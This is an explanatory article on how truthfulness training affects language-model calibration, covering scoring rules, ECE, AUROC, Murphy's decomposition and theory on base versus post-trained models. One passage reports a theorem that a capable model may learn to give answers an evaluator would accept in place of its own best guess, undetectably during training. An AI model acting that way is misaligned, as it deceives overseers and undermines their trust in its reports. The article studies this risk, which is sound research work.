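# Does pushing language models toward truthful answers preserve or damage their calibration?

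## Truthfulness, honesty and the several kinds of confidence

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The confidence of its answers shows in their wording ("certainly", "I think") and in the probabilities the program computes. A model is calibrated if that confidence matches its accuracy, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Developers' efforts to make answers true can preserve, improve or damage calibration.

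Suppose a model correctly answers about half of questions like "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?" If it replies "Astana, I am 99% sure," the answer is true but far more confident than its record justifies. It might instead reply "Perhaps Almaty, but I would give that no better than even odds." That answer is false, since the government moved the capital from Almaty in 1997, but the stated confidence fits the record. Someone who trusts the confident tone of the first reply would be right about Astana but often wrong over a hundred similar questions.

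### Truthful, honest, calibrated

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call an AI system truthful if it states a claim S only when S is true, honest if it states S only when it believes S, and undeluded if it believes S only when S is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, so a system that gives a false answer either believes something false or states something it does not believe. "Belief" here means what the model's internal state represents as true, and Evans and colleagues leave open whether the systems of 2021 had beliefs in any fuller sense. *Representation Engineering* (2023) points out that tests that only compare answers with facts cannot distinguish these two cases. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) therefore compares a model's assertion with the belief it shows consistently elsewhere, so a model with poor knowledge can still be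 rated honest.

None of this yet involves degrees of confidence. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an honest answer as the one that is most probable according to the model's own picture of the world. A model can always be honest in this sense, though not fully truthful, since no model knows everything. But under this definition, a model whose internal state favours Astana by 51% to 49% is honest whether it answers "Astana" or "Astana, beyond doubt". Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, set a stricter standard, under which an honest model can communicate everything it represents internally, including how sure it is, and misrepresents none of it.

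Calibration involves a different comparison, between confidence and results. If p is the confidence attached to an answer, a model is perfectly calibrated when

Pr(the answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p.

Only a body of answers can meet or fail this condition; a single answer cannot. Nor does meeting it make the confidence useful. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that attaches 70% to everything and is right 70% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, and its confidence gives no hint which answers are the wrong ones. (Researchers score confidence with measures such as expected calibration error, the Brier score and the log score.)

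A model can be honest about its confidence but badly calibrated, for example if its internal state assigns 95% confidence to each answer and it reports 95%, but only 60% of its answers are correct. Lin and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a model is calibrated but dishonest because it has learned to imitate a well-calibrated person and its reports do not reflect its own internal state. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly divides honesty into self-knowledge and self-expression.

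Usage of these terms varies. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use "honesty" as an umbrella term that includes truthfulness and calibration. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, defines a "truthful" model as one that sincerely asserts only what it believes. Evans and colleagues would call such a model honest. The document lists "calibrated" separately, and uses it to mean that the model's uncertainty is well founded and that it conveys no more or less confidence than it has.

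Evans and colleagues do consider confidence at one point in their standard of truthfulness. They argue that a statement more than 50% likely to be true may still be unacceptable if its wording suggests much more confidence than it deserves, and that a falsehood is less severe if the system notes its uncertainty. They also observe that a system with no beliefs that makes no statements trivially satisfies all three of their definitions. Making no statements is enough for truthfulness, so a developer who counts only falsehoods will reward silence.

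### Where to read a model's confidence

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the methods for estimating a model's confidence without extra training into three groups, which use the model's probabilities, the consistency between its answers, or its stated certainty. A fourth group uses the network's internal states.

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Answer probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. For example, an answer made of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a probability of about 0.68. Users of chat products normally can't see the token probabilities, so they can't calculate it.

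Sampling confidence can be measured from a model's text output alone. A tester asks the model the same question many times, leaving some randomness in its choice of tokens, and groups the replies by meaning. The sampling confidence is the share of replies in the largest group. If seven of ten replies name Astana in some form and three name Almaty, the model's answer is Astana and its sampling confidence is 70%. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) follow this procedure in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, using a second language model to reduce each reply to a short standard answer.

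Stated confidence is what the model outputs about its own answer, as a number or in words. Testers usually ask for it in the prompt, and the request can take different forms. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, use three: a whole number from 0 to 100, a choice among five labels, and a decision to answer or pass, where a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses two and a pass scores zero. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering has an expected score of p − 2(1 − p), which is better than passing only when p exceeds two thirds. A pass therefore implicitly reports confidence below two thirds.

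Internal confidence comes from the activations, the numbers that the network's layers compute as they process text. A researcher records the activations on many questions, labels each answer right or wrong, and trains a probe (a small classifier or regression) to predict the label. The probe's output on a new question is the internal confidence. What a probe predicts depends on its labels, which differ between papers. Kadavath and colleagues train a classifier on top of the model to predict, before any particular answer exists, whether the model will answer correctly. The probes of Ghosh and colleagues predict whether sampled answers will disagree with one another. Because a probe learns from labelled examples, its calibration depends partly on how the researcher trained it.

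Researchers often treat these readings as interchangeable, which both Ghosh and colleagues and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn against. A claim that a method "hurts calibration" is unclear unless it specifies the reading. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions right, and each time it puts 60% on the letter it picks but adds "I am 95% sure". Its answer probability is calibrated, but its stated confidence is too high. Training on text prediction acts directly on token probabilities, whereas a phrase like "I am 95% sure" reflects how people in the training text expressed their own certainty, and later training may change it again. People's certainty is a poor guide to a model's because people and models can be good at different things. Lin and colleagues note that GPT-3, an OpenAI model of 2020, beat most people on a computer-security quiz but was much worse than they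 were at simple arithmetic. Internal and stated confidence can also differ, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports of one forecasting model.

### One answer, many wordings

Answer probability works best as a measure of confidence when the answer is a single token. To get single-token answers, Kadavath and colleagues label the options with letters and read the probability of each letter. In free text, the model divides its probability among all the phrasings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

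*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example in which a model, asked for the capital of France, assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The model looks uncertain if each wording is counted separately, but the first two answers mean the same thing, and together they give Paris a probability of 0.9. A tester can add these probabilities for short answers, but Lin and colleagues point out that the paraphrases of a complex claim are too many and too hard to delimit for this to work.

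Length also distorts the number. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a twelve-token answer 0.28, even if the extra nine tokens add nothing to the claim. The usual remedy is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 in both cases. Kuhn and colleagues remark that this practice has little theoretical justification. The result is also no longer the probability of the answer, so there is no strong reason to expect it to match a hit rate. The prompt affects the probability too. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, stress that the same answer gets a different probability after a bare question than after a prompt that asks for a guess and a confidence.

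One way to measure confidence in a claim rather than its wording is to show the model its own proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "True". Kadavath and colleagues call this P(True). The other way is to use sampling confidence, which groups replies by meaning. Kuhn and colleagues count two replies as the same if each implies the other in the context of the question, and they use a smaller language model to judge this. However, agreement does not guarantee truth, since a model that repeats one misconception every time has a sampling confidence of 100%.

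Training that only teaches a model to phrase its answers in one standard way will raise its answer probability without changing what the model represents about the world.

### From text prediction to assistant

A base model is trained only to predict text. For each token in a passage, training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it would have given that token a higher probability. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to governors, senators and scraps of web page. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives two sentences about Bush and stops.

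Post-training is all the training that comes after the initial training on text prediction. It usually begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still learns to predict text, but now from examples of good replies to requests.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of whole responses to the same prompt. Developers train a separate reward model to give each response a score r, typically by modeling the probability that a person prefers response A to response B as 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). They then train the language model to produce responses that score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs without a reward model. It widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, relative to the model before DPO training.

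Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores answers by checking whether they are correct instead of by preference. On a mathematics problem with a known solution, or a program with tests to pass, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. In this plain form, a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not the model hedged it.

The Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 model as it stood after each stage of training, so outsiders can measure the model's confidence before and after each one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion more to handle long documents. Instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR follow in that order. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, post-training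 took about nine days out of 56. The text for the second stage deliberately includes instructions and written-out reasoning, so even the "base" model was trained on some post-training material and is not a pure baseline for before-and-after comparisons.

### Interventions aimed at truth

A truthfulness intervention is any training, decoding rule or activation edit meant to make answers truer or more honest. The main kinds are these:

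- RLVR, which rewards correct answers, sometimes with an added reward for well-calibrated stated confidence.
- Training for factual answers, for instance DPO on pairs in which the preferred response contains fewer false claims.
- Training for abstention, so that the model declines questions it would get wrong. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) takes this approach, aiming at the limits of what the model knows and leaving aside any attempt to make it know more.
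- Training of stated confidence itself. Lin and colleagues fine-tune GPT-3 on its own answers, each labelled with the model's accuracy on that type of question.
- Decoding rules, which leave the weights alone and change how the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities.
- Activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. *Representation Engineering* is an early source for this family.

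A reward for truthful answers is limited by what the evaluator, human or machine, knows. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, a sufficiently capable model trained on that feedback will reproduce the evaluator's judgement, including its mistakes. This risk remains even if all the feedback during training is correct, as long as the evaluator would err on other questions. In that case, a model that gives its own best guess and one that gives whatever the evaluator would accept earn the same rewards and cannot be told apart by their behaviour during training. The theorem shows that the dishonest outcome is possible, but not how often real training produces it.

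The list omits ordinary RLHF because it aims at preferred answers rather than true ones. The two targets overlap, since raters often prefer a true answer to a false one, and Evans and colleagues name RLHF among the methods that could improve truthfulness. But Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style, and its reward as a proxy at best. Some preference data involve no judgement of facts. In 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the preferred response came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected response from a model about a fiftieth of that size, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). If a model becomes overconfident after such training, the cause may be pressure toward truth, a preference for confident prose, or a narrower range of wordings, which changes answer probability but not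 other kinds of confidence. Comparisons of models before and after RLHF are therefore only indirect evidence about truthfulness interventions. An experiment that changes only the reward for truth deserves more weight.

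## What the Brier and log scores measure

Even an experiment that changes only the reward for truth needs a score to show whether the model's confidence got better or worse, and one common score can improve while another gets worse.

A model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.3, and 15 of those are right. Its accuracy is 60% and its calibration is perfect. A truthfulness intervention then raises accuracy to 70%: the first 50 questions still yield 45 right answers, but the other 50 now yield 25. The scores depend on what happens to the model's confidence. Three possible outcomes are:

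- A: 0.95 on every answer, which is far too high.
- B: 0.70 on every answer, which matches the overall accuracy.
- C: 0.9 on the first 50 questions and 0.5 on the other 50, which matches the accuracy of each half.

### Scores that favour the true probability

A scoring rule assigns a number to an answer based on the model's confidence q that it is right and whether it is right. The Brier score of an answer is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. The log score is −ln q if the answer is right and −ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. Lower is better for both. An answer given with confidence 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.01 and a log score of 0.105 if it is right, and 0.81 and 2.303 if it is wrong. A model's score is the average over its answers.

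Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. Suppose the probability that an answer is right is p and the model reports q. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

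The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when q = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The expected log score is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

and its slope with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the lowest point is again at q = p.

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Suppose a tester scores each answer by the plain distance between confidence and outcome, without squaring it. If p is 0.7, a report of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.42, while a report of 1 has an expected score of 0.30. A model trained or selected on that rule would learn to exaggerate. Under the Brier score the same exaggeration raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.30. (This property is also why some researchers build the Brier score into the training reward.)

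The two proper scores differ most on confident errors. A wrong answer given with 0.99 confidence has a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of 4.6. At 0.9999, the Brier score barely changes, but the log score doubles to 9.2. A single wrong answer with a confidence of 1 makes a model's average log score infinite, however good its other answers are. The Brier score never exceeds 1, so it is more practical for models that often give a confidence of 1.

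### Murphy's decomposition

A single average mixes several things. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated them in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Group the answers by confidence. Let group k contain a share w of all answers, with confidence c and hit rate h, and let a be the overall accuracy. Then

Brier = Σ w(c − h)² − Σ w(h − a)² + a(1 − a),

where the sums run over the groups. The first sum is reliability, the squared gap between the confidence of each group and its hit rate. It is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. The second sum is resolution, which measures how far the hit rates of the groups spread around the overall accuracy. Resolution lowers the score, so more of it is better. The final term is uncertainty. It depends only on accuracy, and it peaks at 0.25 when half the answers are right.

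Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a short derivation that needs only three scores. The first is the score of the confidences as the model gave them. The second is the score after each confidence is replaced with the hit rate of its group, and the third is the score after every confidence is replaced with the overall accuracy. Reliability is the first score minus the second, resolution is the third minus the second, and uncertainty is the third. In outcome A the scores are 0.2725, 0.21 and 0.21, so reliability is 0.0625. Resolution is zero because a model that attaches 0.95 to everything has only one group.

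| | Before | A: 0.95 on all | B: 0.70 on all | C: 0.9 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.2725 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Log score | 0.468 | 0.935 | 0.611 | 0.509 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

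The log score has the same three parts. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score does. For the log score, uncertainty is the entropy of the accuracy, −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a). The squared gaps give way to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a group with hit rate h and confidence c is

h ln(h/c) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h)/(1 − c)).

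Resolution uses the same formula with *a* in place of *c*. In the example, the log score before the intervention is 0.673 of uncertainty minus 0.205 of resolution. In outcome A, it is 0.611 of uncertainty plus 0.324 of miscalibration, with no resolution to subtract.

The split matters because only one kind of damage is easy to repair. A tester with a set of marked answers could find that the answers model A scores at 0.95 are right 70% of the time and relabel that score as 0.70, which turns outcome A into outcome B. No relabelling turns B into C, because B gives the same number to answers that are right 90% of the time and answers that are right 50% of the time. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove that in general recalibration can improve reliability but cannot restore information the confidence score has lost. For a developer who can recalibrate,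 an intervention that makes a model uniformly overconfident therefore does less lasting harm than one that flattens its confidence. A user who reads only the raw statement "95% sure" is misled just as much by the overconfidence, whether or not a developer could correct it.

Confidences rarely take just a few values, so researchers sort them into bins and use the average confidence in each bin. Binning ignores the variation within each bin, so the three parts no longer add up exactly. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), which used ten bins, the mismatch was at most 0.001 for a probe but 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence. Siegert's three-score method avoids this mismatch by scoring the original confidences. Small samples cause another error. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the decomposition of a finite sample makes the score achievable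 by recalibration look better than it is.

### Why a better model can score worse

In outcome C, the model gets ten more questions right and its confidence is still perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score worsens from 0.15 to 0.17 and its log score from 0.468 to 0.509.

The Brier score changed only because of the second half of the questions, where the hit rate rose from 30% to 50%. A calibrated forecast of an event with probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), so the expected score on those questions rose from 0.21 to 0.25. It got worse because it is harder to predict whether an answer is right when the chance is 50% than when it is 30%. In the decomposition, uncertainty fell by 0.03, which lowered the overall score, but resolution fell by 0.05, which raised it by more.

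The model forecasts whether its own answer is right, and the intervention changed the answers, so the two Brier scores measure forecasts of different events. Even a model that answers every question wrongly gets a perfect Brier score of zero if it assigns each answer a 0% probability of being right.

The value of the answers to a user tells a different story. Take the answer-or-pass scoring of Ghosh and colleagues (one point for a right answer, none for a pass), vary the penalty for a wrong answer, and let the user accept an answer only when the stated confidence makes that worthwhile. The totals over 100 questions are:

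| Points lost per wrong answer | Accept if confidence exceeds | Before | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 42.5 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 35 | 10 | 10 | 35 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 25 | −50 | 0 | 25 |

Outcome C does at least as well as the original at every penalty for errors, and better when the penalty is low. Outcome B loses most of the original's value once the penalty is significant, even though its ECE is zero. Outcome A matches B until the penalty is high enough that the user of a calibrated model would stop accepting its answers. Above that point, A's overconfidence makes it do worse than B.

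Gneiting and Raftery note that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, and that a forecast can score well in one place or season simply because its weather is easier to predict. Two models given the same 100 questions do not meet this condition if each forecasts whether its own answers are correct. On a multiple-choice test, a tester can avoid this problem by scoring the probability that each version of the model puts on every option, because the event "option B is correct" is the same for both versions.

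### Expected calibration error

To calculate ECE, a tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. An ECE of 0.25 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 25 percentage points on average, but it doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

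ECE is not a proper score, which matters because a model can reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, as in outcome B. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tested this on a widely used image classifier. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 images and used that number as the confidence for every prediction on 40,000 others. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, lower than with any of the standard recalibration methods they tested, and accuracy stayed at 85%. But the log score worsened from 0.65 to 1.45, and the Brier score from 0.23 to 0.28. This method would have looked best in a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE, and Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report little else, including early studies of language models.

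Sampling error also inflates measured ECE. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the hit rate in each bin will differ from the average confidence by chance, and these differences cannot cancel out because ECE uses absolute gaps. If the model in the example had true hit rates of exactly 90% and 30%, its measured ECE on a fresh set of 100 questions would still average about 0.04. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models and that the number of bins strongly affects the result. It recommends bins with equal numbers of answers. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) instead subtracts an estimate of the bias. Without some correction of this kind, a small change in ECE after an intervention is weak evidence that calibration changed.

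The most serious weakness of ECE for before-and-after comparisons is that it depends on accuracy. If a model assigns 100% confidence to every answer, all its answers fall into one bin with average confidence 1 and accuracy a, so its ECE is 1 − a. Its average Brier score is also 1 − a, because each right answer scores 0 and each wrong answer scores 1. Any training that raises accuracy will lower both numbers, even if the model still assigns 100% confidence to every answer.

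Training can make a real model more confident even as its ECE improves. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used RLVR to train the open 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. After training, the Brier score was also 0.37, which is 1 minus the accuracy, and AUROC was 0.50, so the model was claiming near-certainty on practically every answer. Before training, its average confidence was at most about 93%, because ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

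Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, measured how far accuracy drives such comparisons in general. They compared small with large models, and models with and without extended reasoning, on five sets of questions. Larger gaps in accuracy went with larger gaps in ECE, with a correlation of −0.67. They then repeated the comparisons in three ways that control for accuracy:

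- keeping only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong;
- reweighting one model's right and wrong answers to match the other's accuracy;
- pooling both models' answers and asking each model to judge all of them.

In only 28% of 120 comparisons did the model with the better raw ECE stay ahead under all three controls.

Yang and colleagues recommend reweighting as the default, but it can be misleading for judging an intervention. Reweighting outcome C, which is perfectly calibrated, to the original accuracy of 60% lowers the hit rate to 85% for answers at 0.9 and to 39% for those at 0.5, so ECE rises from 0 to 0.08. The model looks overconfident only because its confidence fits its actual accuracy, not the reweighted one. Keeping only the questions with matching outcomes has a similar effect, since it discards the ones that the intervention fixed. The shared pool avoids both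 problems because the two versions forecast the same events. However, it measures how well a model judges answers it is given, some of which it did not write, and Yang and colleagues note that models may favour their own.

### AUROC

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. It is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. Before the intervention there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,575 of them and the same confidence in 750, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. In each of outcomes A and B, all answers have the same confidence, so every pair is a tie and AUROC is 0.50.

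Halving all of a model's confidences would not change its AUROC, so AUROC cannot detect overconfidence. It is still a useful complement to ECE, because a model that reports its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer gets a good ECE but a chance-level AUROC of 0.5.

AUROC is also hard to compare between models. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that each model makes its own mistakes, so each AUROC describes a different sorting task. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) makes the stronger claim that the measure encourages researchers to accept lower accuracy. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) provides evidence against that claim. Across the 523 image classifiers it examined, the correlation between AUROC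 and accuracy was only 0.03, and the classifier with the highest AUROC was also the fourth most accurate.

So AUROC doesn't generally favour inaccurate models, but it can still mislead about a particular intervention. In outcome C, all ten repaired errors came from the original model's low-confidence half. Correcting these easily identified errors lowered AUROC from 0.81 to 0.74, although no user would be worse off.

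*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* proposes tracking the error rate as the model answers fewer questions, dropping its least confident answers first. This measure depends on both accuracy and ordering. If the model in the example answers only its 50 most confident questions, the error rate is 10% both before the intervention and in outcome C. If it answers every question, the rate is 40% before the intervention and 30% in outcome C. In outcomes A and B, confidence can't be used to choose which questions to drop, so the expected error rate stays at 30%.

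### Three confidence signals on the same answers

The decomposition is most useful when researchers compare several measures of confidence in the same answers. Accuracy and uncertainty are then the same for each measure, so any difference in the Brier score must come from reliability or resolution. Ghosh and colleagues made this comparison with five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using factual questions and mathematics problems. They had predicted that sampling confidence would have the best ECE and stated confidence the worst. The prediction failed because the three ECEs on the full test data fell between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to rank.

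They then took the 842 questions for which they had all three readings. The models answered 28% of these correctly.

| Reading | ECE (15 bins) | ECE (10 bins) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal confidence | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling confidence | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

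Stated confidence has the best ECE of the three and sampling confidence has the worst. The Brier score reverses that order. Sampling confidence is slightly less reliable than stated confidence, perhaps because ten samples give only a coarse measure of agreement, but it has twice the resolution. A constant confidence of 28% would have a Brier score of 0.202, so stated confidence improves on a constant by 0.031 and sampling confidence by 0.056. ECE also depends on the number of bins. Internal confidence is clearly worse than stated confidence with 15 bins but nearly equal to it with ten.

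Stated confidence has a low ECE because its values cluster near the average hit rate, as in outcome B. The ECE was also calculated after the values had been recalibrated. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, the recalibrated values never exceeded 0.50. Before recalibration, when Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. The small reliability term is therefore not evidence that these models state their confidence accurately when asked.

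The resolution figures also need some caution because the 842 questions come from tasks of different difficulty, and a signal that only reflected which task a question belonged to would earn some resolution. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the agreement between the recalibrated signals to these differences. The models are also small and all from one family. Ghosh and colleagues planned to compare a base model with its post-trained version, but had to drop the comparison because the base model used essentially two of the five confidence labels. The results therefore show which measures can mislead, but do not establish how post-training affects confidence.

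### What a study needs to report

To show whether a truthfulness intervention preserved or damaged calibration, a study needs these figures for the model before and after, on the same questions:

- Accuracy, and the share of questions the model declined. A model that declines hard questions changes the set of answers that every other score covers.
- The reading of confidence and the exact prompt. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, three ways of asking for stated confidence gave rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 would mean the same order.
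- Average confidence minus accuracy, which shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.
- The Brier or log score, with reliability, resolution and uncertainty given separately and the bins described. ECE can accompany these figures but cannot replace them.
- AUROC, together with the error rate when the model answers only its most confident half, or some other fixed share.
- The same scores after recalibration on separate questions. Ashukha and colleagues found that the ranking of methods by log score could change after this step, which separates a distorted scale from lost information.
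- A score for an event that stays fixed, such as the probability of each option in a multiple-choice test or of each answer in a shared pool.
- An interval for the change in score. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) takes the difference between two models' Brier scores on each question and resamples the questions 10,000 times, so that variation in difficulty between questions does not drown out the difference between the models. It uses only questions that both models answered, because missing answers are not random.

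## What theory predicts for each training objective

The log score is used to grade models and also to train them. In text prediction, the loss on each token is the log score of the model's forecast of that token. Because the log score is strictly proper, a model with the lowest possible loss would assign every continuation its true probability, and would therefore be calibrated. No real model achieves this, but calibration is a much weaker requirement than matching every true probability.

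### Text prediction and easy improvements

If a predictor gives a confidence of 0.7 to a group of answers and 60% of them are right, replacing each 0.7 with 0.6 would lower the average log loss by 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.02. If such a simple correction still lowers the loss, training has not finished.

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its outputs lowers its expected loss. Answers that a calibrated predictor labels 0.7 are right 70% of the time, so no other label would give them a lower expected loss. Relabelling each output of a miscalibrated predictor with its actual hit rate lowers the loss.

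Training does not always end in this state. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample with logistic regression, a simple method that fits one S-shaped curve. Half the examples belong to class 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half belong to class 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is 0 below −1, 0.5 from −1 to 1, and 1 above that. The best-fitting curve rises throughout the middle region, so most of its probabilities there are wrong. Relabelling the predicted probabilities would fix this, but logistic regression cannot represent the result.

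A large neural network can represent such a relabelling with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues therefore expect well-trained networks to have already made these gains, though they offer this as a heuristic, not a theorem. They do prove that if no gentle relabelling can lower the squared loss by more than 0.0001, then the smooth calibration error, a measure related to ECE, is at most 0.01.

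The model must also have no easy reductions in loss left on new data, not only on its training data. Developers trained earlier image classifiers on small data sets until the classifiers fitted the training examples almost perfectly, and many were overconfident. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest this is why base models are more consistently calibrated.

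Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the argument to whole texts. They divide plausible strings into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Let p be the distribution of real text, which they assume contains no errors, and let p̂ be the model's distribution. A is the set of strings to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Their measure of miscalibration is

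δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|,

the gap between how often the model produces a string from A and how often real text contains one.

Now multiply the probability of every string in A by a factor s, and rescale so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The loss changes by

−p(A) ln s + ln(1 − p̂(A) + s·p̂(A)),

and the slope of this expression at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A). So δ is the steepness of the loss with respect to a single adjustable number, and if it is not zero, some other value of s gives a lower loss. For example, if strings from A make up 50% of the model's output but 40% of real text, setting s to 2/3 lowers the loss by 0.02.

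A small δ is easy to achieve. It requires calibration at only one threshold, and even a model that gives every string the same probability has a δ of zero.

### From tokens to meanings

Since one answer has many wordings, calibrated token probabilities do not guarantee calibrated answers. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore extend the argument to sampling confidence.

If a base model has 70% sampling confidence on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right, it could lower its loss by reducing the probability of every wording of its most likely answer to those questions. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated for a given grouping of replies exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss.

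A language model can only make such an adjustment token by token, starting with the first. It therefore needs some internal estimate, before it has produced a word, of how likely its reply is to end up meaning "Paris". Given such estimates at each point in the reply, Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small additional circuit is enough to make the adjustment. The remaining link is an assumption: that training on text finds every improvement that is easy to learn. The full argument is therefore a conjecture with some proved parts, and it leads to three predictions:

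- Base models that answer directly are calibrated.
- Training on rewards can break calibration, because it no longer minimises the log loss.
- Written-out reasoning can break calibration, because the model has no good estimate of its final answer before it works through the problem.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models were as well calibrated as large ones. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

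Base models that wrote out their reasoning on math problems were underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the others.

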